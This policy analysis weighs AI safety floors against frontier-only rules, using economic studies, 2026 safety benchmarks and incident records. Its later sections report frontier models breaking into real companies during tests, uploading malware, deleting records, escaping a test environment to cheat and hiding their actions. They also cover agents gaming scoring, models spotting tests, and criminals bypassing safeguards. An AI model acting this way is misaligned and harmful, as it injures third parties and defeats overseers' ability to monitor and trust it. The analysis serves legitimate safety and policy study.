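For decades, France has regulated companies more heavily once they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. About three times as many had 40–45 employees as had 50–55. Part of this gap would exist without the rule, since small firms are more common than large ones, but the number of firms drops abruptly at the threshold.

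Firms stay small partly by innovating less. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, then dips just below 50 employees. To test whether the threshold caused the dip, Aghion and colleagues studied how firms responded when foreign demand grew for products they already exported. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45–49 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow.

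In the paper's model, the effect is strongest just below the line because the rule works like a tax of about 2.6% on all the profits of a firm with at least 50 employees. Suppose a firm has 13 products that each earn €100,000, and a 14th would take it over the line. That product would raise the firm's pre-tax profit to €1.4 million, but the tax would take about €36,000 of that. The firm would gain only about €64,000 from the new product, while a firm already over the line would gain about €97,400.

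Under the paper's assumptions about the cost of research, the rule reduces innovation by about 60% at the first firm and about 5% at the second. The estimated loss of innovation across the whole economy is 5.7%, but this figure is uncertain. It ranges from about 1% to 10.5% across the middle half of the tax values estimated from the data, and it also changes with other assumptions.

The loss was almost entirely in minor innovations. The dip in patenting just below 50 employees nearly disappears for the most-cited tenth of patents. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm will accept the duties of reaching 50 employees for a big enough idea, but not for a small improvement.

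This is fairly reassuring about how a frontier rule would affect today's leading AI developers, since they would be far above any sensible threshold. Developers just below it would have the strongest reason to hold back. If the threshold were based on computing power, they might train smaller models, which would be harmless or even useful if those models were also less dangerous. But they might instead reach the same capability with less computing power, and the rule would then miss models it was meant to cover. A developer that decided to cross the threshold might also prefer to cross it in one large jump, which would give evaluators less warning than several small steps.

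A regulator could reduce these problems by adding duties gradually, so that no single step was very expensive. Applying minimum requirements to every developer would remove the threshold, but every newcomer would then have to pay to comply, whereas the French rule exempts new firms until they grow.

Firms do not always react this strongly to thresholds. Aghion and colleagues note that researchers often cannot see a cluster of firms below thresholds in other countries. They think the French cluster is clearer because inspectors and unions enforce the law more strictly. An unenforced AI threshold would probably not distort developers' decisions much, but it also wouldn't protect anyone.

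### Apps that never appeared

When a minimum standard drives out a product with few users, the loss may be larger than it looks. Every successful product had few users at first, so a rule that discourages new products may prevent some that would have become popular.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tests for this effect using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It limited how developers could use personal data and required them to protect it. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

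The number of available apps fell by about a third around the time the law took effect. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little. The fall in new apps mattered more. Janßen and colleagues estimate that 47% fewer apps entered the market after the law took effect. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%.

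The number of successful new apps fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, they would have cancelled mainly the ones that would fail. In the paper's model of the market, the long-run loss of new apps reduces the benefit to users by 32%. This estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, which improved somewhat. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend.

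The main weakness of this study is that it has no comparison group. The law covered any app with European users, and apps from developers in countries such as Japan and India disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. That could mean the law had worldwide effects, or that something else was removing apps everywhere.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Google, rather than the GDPR, caused the drop in the number of apps in its store. Google began removing outdated apps on a large scale at about the same time, and had improved its detection of copies and other poor-quality apps. Apple's store, which was also subject to the GDPR, saw no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered several of Google's policy changes but thought the timing did not fit. They also found that apps requesting sensitive permissions were about twice as likely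 to leave within a quarter as those requesting none, though Google was also acting against apps that mishandled personal data.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that the law caused a third of apps to exit. The evidence on new apps is stronger, because the number entering Apple's store also fell by about half. The number of successful new apps did not fall much less than the total, although it should have if Google had only been filtering out worthless copies. Whatever caused the decline, it prevented many apps that people would have used.

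A floor that covered every product built with AI could have a similar effect. Small companies launch many such products without knowing which will succeed, and they would not launch some of them if they first had to pay for an evaluation. A regulator could avoid most of this loss by testing the underlying model once, so that companies building on it did not need to repeat the tests. A rule for frontier models would directly affect far fewer products, and frontier developers can measure much of what a model can do before release. A leading developer is unlikely to cancel a flagship model because of the cost of testing it. A floor poses a greater risk to innovation in foundation models, because it could discourage a small developer that would later have become a leader.

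### Raising the bar at the top

The rules for devices, companies and apps were legal requirements. A government could instead set a demanding voluntary standard and let developers who meet it display a certificate. eBay tried something similar in 2009, when it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to earn. Sellers without a badge could keep trading.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compared about 400 categories of goods on eBay. The site set the same new requirements for its seller badge in every category, but many more sellers lost the badge in some categories than in others. In the most affected categories, the quality of new sellers became more varied, with better sellers at the top and worse ones at the bottom.

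For example, suppose there are equal numbers of sellers with qualities of 1, 2 and 3, and buyers can see only whether a seller has a badge. If the badge requires a quality of at least 2, buyers will pay 2.5 to a seller with a badge, the average quality in that group, and 1 to a seller without one. If the badge requires a quality of 3, the prices become 3 and 1.5. The stricter badge separates the middle sellers from the best and groups them with the worst, so the best and worst sellers gain and the middle sellers lose.

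Among existing sellers, only those who lost their badge and regained it within three months improved significantly. Leaders who kept their badge throughout and sellers who remained without one did not. Hui and colleagues estimate that buyers gained roughly 2% overall. According to the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), most of the gain was in categories with more complaints, where quality may matter more to buyers.

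The badge provided information, but it also brought lower fees and a higher position in search results. A certificate for AI safeguards would probably need similar rewards, such as government contracts open only to certified models. It would then mainly motivate developers just short of the standard who could reach it cheaply. It would give those already above it no reason to go further.

Such a certificate would do little about the developers with the weakest safeguards. On eBay, a higher bar made entry more attractive to poor sellers. That effect is less likely with AI developers, because there are few of them and buyers can often look up their individual test results. But Hui told the American Economic Association that a platform mainly trying to weed out very bad sellers, as Uber might with drivers, may do better to lower the bar for its badge. A certificate that most AI developers could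 earn would make those without it stand out.

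## Test results: which AI developers would fail a safety floor

Several groups tested models from competing developers in 2026, so we can check whether a safety floor would mainly catch weak, cheap models. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked at or near the top of every comparison that included both. The order below them varied from test to test, and some of the richest developers did badly.

### Who did well and who did badly

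*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, from leaking private data to self-replication. Most of the team works at research institutes in Beijing.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December, covers newer models. It launched with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two benchmarks measure the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives more of the cheating results.

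The table lists some of the best and worst results from these and two earlier comparisons. The percentages are failure rates, so lower is better. The Future of Life Institute's scores run from 0 to 4.3, and higher is better.

| Comparison | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, all risks | Claude, with DeepSeek and GPT level or close behind | Gemini and Llama, which were less steady under attack |
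| Gray Swan, cheating by agents | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Gray Swan, public contest in November | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 0.3% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 11.4% |
| Arena, dangerous requests to open-weight agents | Inkling 2 Small 3.6%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 8.4% | MiniMax M3.1 Flash 44.2% |
| Future of Life Institute, company practices | Anthropic 2.66; OpenAI 2.28 | DeepSeek 0.47; Mistral 0.33 |

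DeepSeek is close to the top of Tong and colleagues' comparison but second from last in the Future of Life Institute's. The main reason is probably that Tong and colleagues graded only what the models did, while the institute also graded company policies. A developer can publish very little and still train a model that refuses harmful requests.

Results also vary among models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If a regulator allowed at most 10%, Google could sell the first model but not the other two. Such a floor would apply to each model separately, so a company with a good reputation might still have to withdraw or repair some of its models.

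How many models fail also depends on how hard the test is. Tong and colleagues found that nearly all models did well on established tests for harmful content, such as hate speech and help with crimes, but much worse on newer risks, such as agents acting recklessly on their own. Llama models looked safe when testers asked for harmful content directly, but their failure rates rose at least severalfold under attack, while Claude's sometimes fell. Almost every developer would therefore pass a floor based on direct requests for familiar kinds of harmful content.

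### Do weak and cheap models fail more often?

A good deal of evidence suggests that open-weight models, which are usually cheap, have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

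The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers tried to bypass the safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government is not a neutral judge of a foreign rival, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. One American model also matched the performance of DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, so DeepSeek's weaker safeguards did not come with a cost advantage.

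Model size also seems to matter. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an organization that develops standard AI benchmarks. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then in versions meant to get past its safeguards. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the average increase was about 21 percentage points. Together, these averages imply that the five larger models were, on average, no less safe under attack than with plain requests. Maple and colleagues call the difference between smaller and larger models tentative because they tested so few.

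But several results contradict the claim that weak and cheap models are the ones that fail. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two of the four flagship models it tested had far weaker safeguards than the other two. Whitehead (2026) wrote in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on the cheating test, but InternetUA reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed, did worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so its result fits the claim about price, but Grok 4.7's result doesn't fit the claim about either price or capability.

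Some open-weight models also did well. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. They may be robust, but Maple and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that a model may have misunderstood the altered request or refused anything that looked like an attack. Arena's results are easier to interpret. MiniMax's model complied about twelve times as often as Inkling 2 Small, although both are open-weight.

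Cheap open-weight models are therefore more likely to fail than expensive closed ones, but models within each group vary too much for a regulator to use price or openness instead of testing.

### When a safety score measures capability

Less capable models could still be the main ones to fail a safety floor if the test partly measured capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined whether many well-known safety benchmarks had this problem.

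The researchers first combined dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. For many benchmarks, the two rankings were very similar. A test of truthfulness, for example, may ask questions that people often get wrong, and a model that knows more will make fewer mistakes even if its developer has done no work on honesty. On a test of dangerous knowledge, however, where knowing less earns a better score, more capable models did worse.

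Suppose, for example, that a model's safety score is usually 40 plus half its capability score. Models with capability scores of 20, 50 and 80 would then get safety scores of 50, 65 and 80. A safety floor of 60 would ban only the weakest model, which is also the least able to help anyone build a weapon. Its developer could pass by training a more capable model without doing any safety work, and that model might well be more dangerous.

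The same floor would miss a careless frontier developer. A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 70 would pass easily, despite being 10 points less safe than expected for its capability. A regulator could catch this developer by comparing each model with others of similar capability. But the weakest model in the example, with its score of 50, would then pass too, and passing it makes sense only if weak models can do little harm.

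More recent results suggest that the connection between safety and capability depends on the test and on how the developer trained the model. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimized for long chains of reasoning, was more vulnerable than the standard model on several measures, despite its better reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, however, resisted attacks on the basic safety tests much better than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tong and colleagues attribute such changes largely to safety training and to what each model was tuned for, though two pairs of models are not much evidence for a general rule.

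A weak model can score better on safety because it cannot give a dangerous answer to a request too complicated for it to follow. Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and they recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores. A floor based only on unsafe answers might therefore be too easy for weak models, while one based on truthfulness would be too hard for them.

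The Artificial Analysis index also counts answers to harmless requests. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes it a better basis for a floor than most general safety benchmarks. Capability could still affect the scores, because a more capable model may be better at telling a harmful chemistry question from a harmless one, but that skill makes a model safer, unlike knowing more trivia. Before adopting any test, a regulator could run it on a few dozen models to see how closely the results correlate with capability.

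### A floor applied to the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index scores nine developers, using evidence collected up to 3 June. A score of 0.7 earns a D−, the lowest passing grade, and 2.0 earns a C. In the table, 0.7 is the lenient safety floor and 2.0 is the strict one.

The capability scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which in October ranked models on tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places. Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with a score of 50, so no developer except Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored above 50. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

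The last column is a rough guide to price, since closed models usually cost more to use.

| Developer | Overall score | Floor of 0.7 | Floor of 2.0 | Grade for current harms | Best capability score | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Pass | Pass | B− | 58 (1st) | Closed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Pass | Pass | C | 57 (2nd) | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Pass | Pass | C | 50 (3rd) | Closed |
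| Meta | 1.32 | Pass | Fail | D− | 50 or less | Some open-weight |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Pass | Fail | C− | 46 or less | Open-weight |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Pass | Fail | C− | 50 or less | Some open-weight |
| xAI | 0.65 | Fail | Fail | F | 50 or less | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Fail | Fail | D− | 46 or less | Open-weight |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Fail | Fail | F | 50 or less | Some open-weight |

Three developers fail the lenient floor: xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European). xAI sells closed models, while DeepSeek and Mistral are known for open-weight ones. Z.ai and Alibaba, which also publish open-weight models, pass by less than 0.2 points. So the developers that fail at this level are not simply the low-cost ones.

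Only the three developers with the most capable models pass the strict floor, so in practice it would work almost like a rule against being behind in capability. This is partly because the overall score rewards things that large companies can afford more easily, such as extensive testing programmes and detailed safety frameworks. It also rewards tests for dangerous capabilities, which a developer with a weak model has less reason to run.

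The result would be different if the floor were a C− on the current harms grade alone. Z.ai and Alibaba would pass, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would fail. The institute noted that Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks, but only four of the nine indicators behind this grade are benchmark results. The others include watermarking, privacy and military use, so even this grade doesn't measure safeguards alone.

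Small differences in judgement could also decide who passes. Google DeepMind clears the strict floor of 2.0 by a hundredth of a point. The overall score is the average of seven experts' grades. If one expert had graded Google DeepMind one step lower throughout, its score would have fallen to about 1.97. Raising the floor to 2.3 would fail both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, leaving only Anthropic.

### What the scores leave out

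Automated test results can be wrong. If a model gives unsafe answers to 11% of 264 requests, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. The MLCommons test has only 24 requests for each type of harm, such as weapons or privacy, so the margin for each type is about 13 points. Maple and colleagues also found that the language models they used as judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. A regulator would need a much larger test, and some human checking, before banning a model that narrowly failed.

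A single failure rate also doesn't show what happens when someone keeps trying. In Arena's test, according to 凤凰网科技, models complied with dangerous requests in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. For MiniMax's model, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If each attempt had been independent of the others, the second figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently. The average model would pass a floor that allowed failure in 20% of runs, but not one that allowed failure on 20% of requests within five attempts. The second floor better reflects the risk from a determined attacker.

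None of these rates measures real harm. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity. As it points out, capability limits how much help a model can give. A weak model that complies with half of all requests may therefore be less dangerous than an expert one that complies with 3%. The type of harm also matters, but a combined score counts all types as equally serious. Arena's models, for example, complied with 18.9% of requests for help with scams and 11.6% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

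Bengio and colleagues note that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted crime is. Researchers therefore cannot yet check these scores against enough real cases to say how much harm a given improvement in a developer's score would prevent.

The scores for open-weight models are for the versions their developers released. CTC at West Point thinks users could probably remove the guardrails from any such model. Inkling 2 Small's 3.6% is good evidence of what ordinary users will encounter, but little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with a modified copy. A floor for open-weight models would have to test how well the safeguards survive modification, or rely on limits to the model's dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's index already has an indicator for protecting safeguards from further training, but it is one of 37.

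Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models' ability to recognize tests has become more common, and that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, its score will overstate its safety. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so this error would tend to favour frontier developers over laggards. Arena took its 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations, which should make them harder to recognize as tests, although the offline setting might still reveal that they are. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which helps prevent models from learning the answers in training, but a model can still notice that an unfamiliar question looks like a test.

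## Incident records and the spread of capabilities: where the risk lies

Incident records document some of what has gone wrong with AI outside safety tests. In 2026, models from the developers with the best safety scores broke into real organizations' systems. But many of the people AI has harmed were victims of systems that needed no frontier capability, such as image generators that undress people in photographs.

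### Break-ins by frontier models

Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all entered real organizations' systems during testing. Most of these cases happened because a configuration error gave the models internet access during "capture the flag" exercises run by a contractor called Irregular. In these exercises, which should have been offline, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a piece of secret text.

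Anthropic reported four such incidents, and Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes three involving Gemini. The table covers the best-documented cases.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
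| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it recognized its mistake |
| Gemini | Entered three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository | Stopped when it recognized that the companies were real |

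In the fourth Anthropic case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Meta said one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

OpenAI's best-known case was different because its agent found its own way out of the test environment, through a previously unknown vulnerability. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's models escaped to cheat on an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the agents had tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic found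 no such attempt in Claude's four incidents.

Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models behind these break-ins got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. But weaker models tend to lack persistence. Each of the Claude runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and a model that loses track of its plan after an hour would probably have stopped before it did much damage.

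The other factor was the model's conduct. Anthropic found that it was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the target was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

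More capable models do not always behave worse. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Regulators therefore have to test a model's behavior separately rather than infer it from the model's capability.

Such a test might still have missed the problem. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Monitoring looks more promising. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the attack, because that reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated.

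The tests were also part of the risk because dangerous-capability tests run without safeguards. A rule that requires more of them creates more opportunities for a break-in unless it also requires secure test environments. Even a correctly configured test can go wrong. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

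A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm. Alan Chan, also of GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

These incidents were accidents, but AISI also measures how well models can carry out deliberate attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI exercise called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find.

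AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models in the title solved it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises.

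Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-run company.

The danger can rise sharply with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, where its successors succeeded. Models may pose no threat to a hard target until they reach a certain level of skill, after which they succeed routinely. Much weaker models can already break into some poorly defended targets. For now, organizations with good security mainly have to worry about frontier models, while those with bad security also have to worry about weaker ones.

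### Harms that need little capability

Making sexual images of people without their consent takes very little capability by current standards. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok turned ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images and posted them on X, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Other people make such images with small open-weight generators that run on a home computer and that no company can switch off.

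Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, do not need a frontier model either. In 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. But leading developers such as OpenAI and Google face similar lawsuits. Long conversations with vulnerable people seem to be a problem across the industry, so a minimum standard that required testing for this harm might bind OpenAI as well as smaller companies.

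Criminals and spies also use open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to generate the commands it ran on infected computers. These were simple commands for collecting system information and copying documents. The security company Cato Networks found that two chatbots sold to criminals as WormGPT ran on existing models, one on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed Grok. The sellers of both chatbots had written instructions to get round the original model's safeguards.

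More serious attacks are harder to trace to a type of developer. *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* (Curry, 2026) describes the first time Google's threat researchers had seen a hacking group use an AI-generated exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The group designed the exploit to bypass multifactor authentication. This shows that criminals can already get advanced help, but it isn't evidence that they prefer open-weight models.

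Frontier testing would do almost nothing about harmful images or companion chatbots. The capability they require has been cheap to obtain for years, so making the leading developers wait cannot delay its spread.

### What incident records miss

The available records can't support a comparison of how many incidents each kind of developer has caused. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor based on news reports. One entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), covers break-ins during testing by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Counting entries gives one incident, but counting affected companies gives a much larger number.

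News-based records also over-represent well-known developers. Reporters will write about almost any break-in involving OpenAI, but they may never learn which model a fraudster used to write a convincing email. Suppose leading developers and obscure ones each cause 100 incidents, but journalists report 40 from the first group and 5 from the second. In the database, the leaders would appear to cause eight times as much harm.

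The developer's own records create a similar bias. Anthropic can search its logs. It reviewed 141,006 test runs for its first report, in July, and found three incidents. That search missed some runs, so the January incident went undetected until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

A developer that keeps poor logs, or never looks at them, will have fewer incidents on record. Even a rich company can be slow to disclose what it knows. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, and Irregular says it notified the labs in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, on the day the Wall Street Journal reported them.

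The bias is worst for open-weight models. When someone misuses Claude through Anthropic's service, Anthropic may notice and publish a threat report. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer gets no record of how it is used. Threat reports from closed developers cannot show whether attackers prefer closed models, because those are the only models these developers can monitor. Some victims also never find out that their attacker used AI.

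These gaps are a reason to rely more on capability tests than on incident counts when judging future danger. They also mean that a low count of recorded crimes involving a cheap open-weight model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### How far behind the followers are

The capability lag determines how long a dangerous ability stays confined to the frontier. Researchers usually measure it by finding an older frontier model that scored about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. The table shows recent estimates.

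| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cyber capability, mid-2026 | Two leading open-weight models and the closed frontier | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, general capability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
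| Epoch AI, general capability, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The general four-month figure comes from an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI also uses this index to compare countries. The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

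The measured lag depends heavily on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on general capability, while AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, a test that requires a long series of steps, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was itself behind the cyber frontier. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but nearly seven on the long one. Lagging developers seem to copy individual skills faster than the ability to combine them over many hours, and that ability matters most for an autonomous attack.

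It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had found a lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so its newer estimate suggests followers are catching up. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap in general capability had widened slightly since October 2025. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that frontier models made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

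Moonshot's Kimi K3, a later open-weight model released in July, did not immediately repeat it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models. It did better than GLM-5.2, though, and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits.

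If the lag stays between four and eight months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and July 2027. That is only an extrapolation, but a government that takes a year to write a rule should allow for it.

Followers also make older capabilities cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of short cyber tasks that both could solve every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 at $12.50. These figures use advertised prices, and a low price is little help if a model stops early on a harder task. Still, a criminal who attacks thousands of poorly defended targets may care more about the price per attempt than about using the best model.

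### Why attackers choose the weakest safeguards

FAR.AI argued that an attacker whose request is refused by one model will try another. A simple example shows what this implies for regulation and where the argument no longer holds.

Suppose a frontier model, A, gives any attacker it helps a 10% chance of success but blocks 99% of attempts. A less capable model, B, gives only a 4% chance but blocks nothing. If 100 attackers each try A once, on average one gets help, and the expected number of successes is 0.1. If they all try B instead, the expected number is 4. Attackers who can choose will therefore use B.

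| Situation | Successes per 100 using A | Successes per 100 using B | Attackers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither blocks anything | 10 | 4 | A |
| A blocks 99% | 0.1 | 4 | B |
| A blocks 99.9% | 0.01 | 4 | B |
| Both block 99% | 0.1 | 0.04 | A |
| B catches up, and only A blocks 99% | 0.1 | 10 | B |

Improving A's safeguards from 99% to 99.9% doesn't reduce successful attacks, because attackers weren't using A. Strengthening them helps only until they block 60% of attempts, when A becomes no more useful to an attacker than B. After that, a regulator who wants fewer successful attacks has to do something about B. If B also blocked 99%, attackers would return to A and successes would fall from 4 to 0.1. Further improvements to A would then be worthwhile again.

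This is the best argument for a safeguard floor, but it holds only if a floor on B works. If B is an open-weight model, users can remove its safeguards, which puts the example back in the second row. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

Persistence can also lead attackers to choose A over B. If A blocks each attempt independently, someone who tries 51 times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. At that point A is as useful to the attacker as B, and with more attempts it is more useful. Developers can prevent this by banning accounts that keep making dangerous requests, so a floor should probably cover monitoring and bans as well as refusal rates.

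Attackers sometimes choose the better-protected model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Commentators wondered why the group had used a closely watched American service when China has many models of its own. Perhaps Claude was so much better that it was worth the risk of discovery, or perhaps the attackers found it easy to pass off their work as legitimate security testing. The case shows that A's safeguards can matter even when B is freely available, but not how many other attackers chose an open-weight model, because nobody could observe them.

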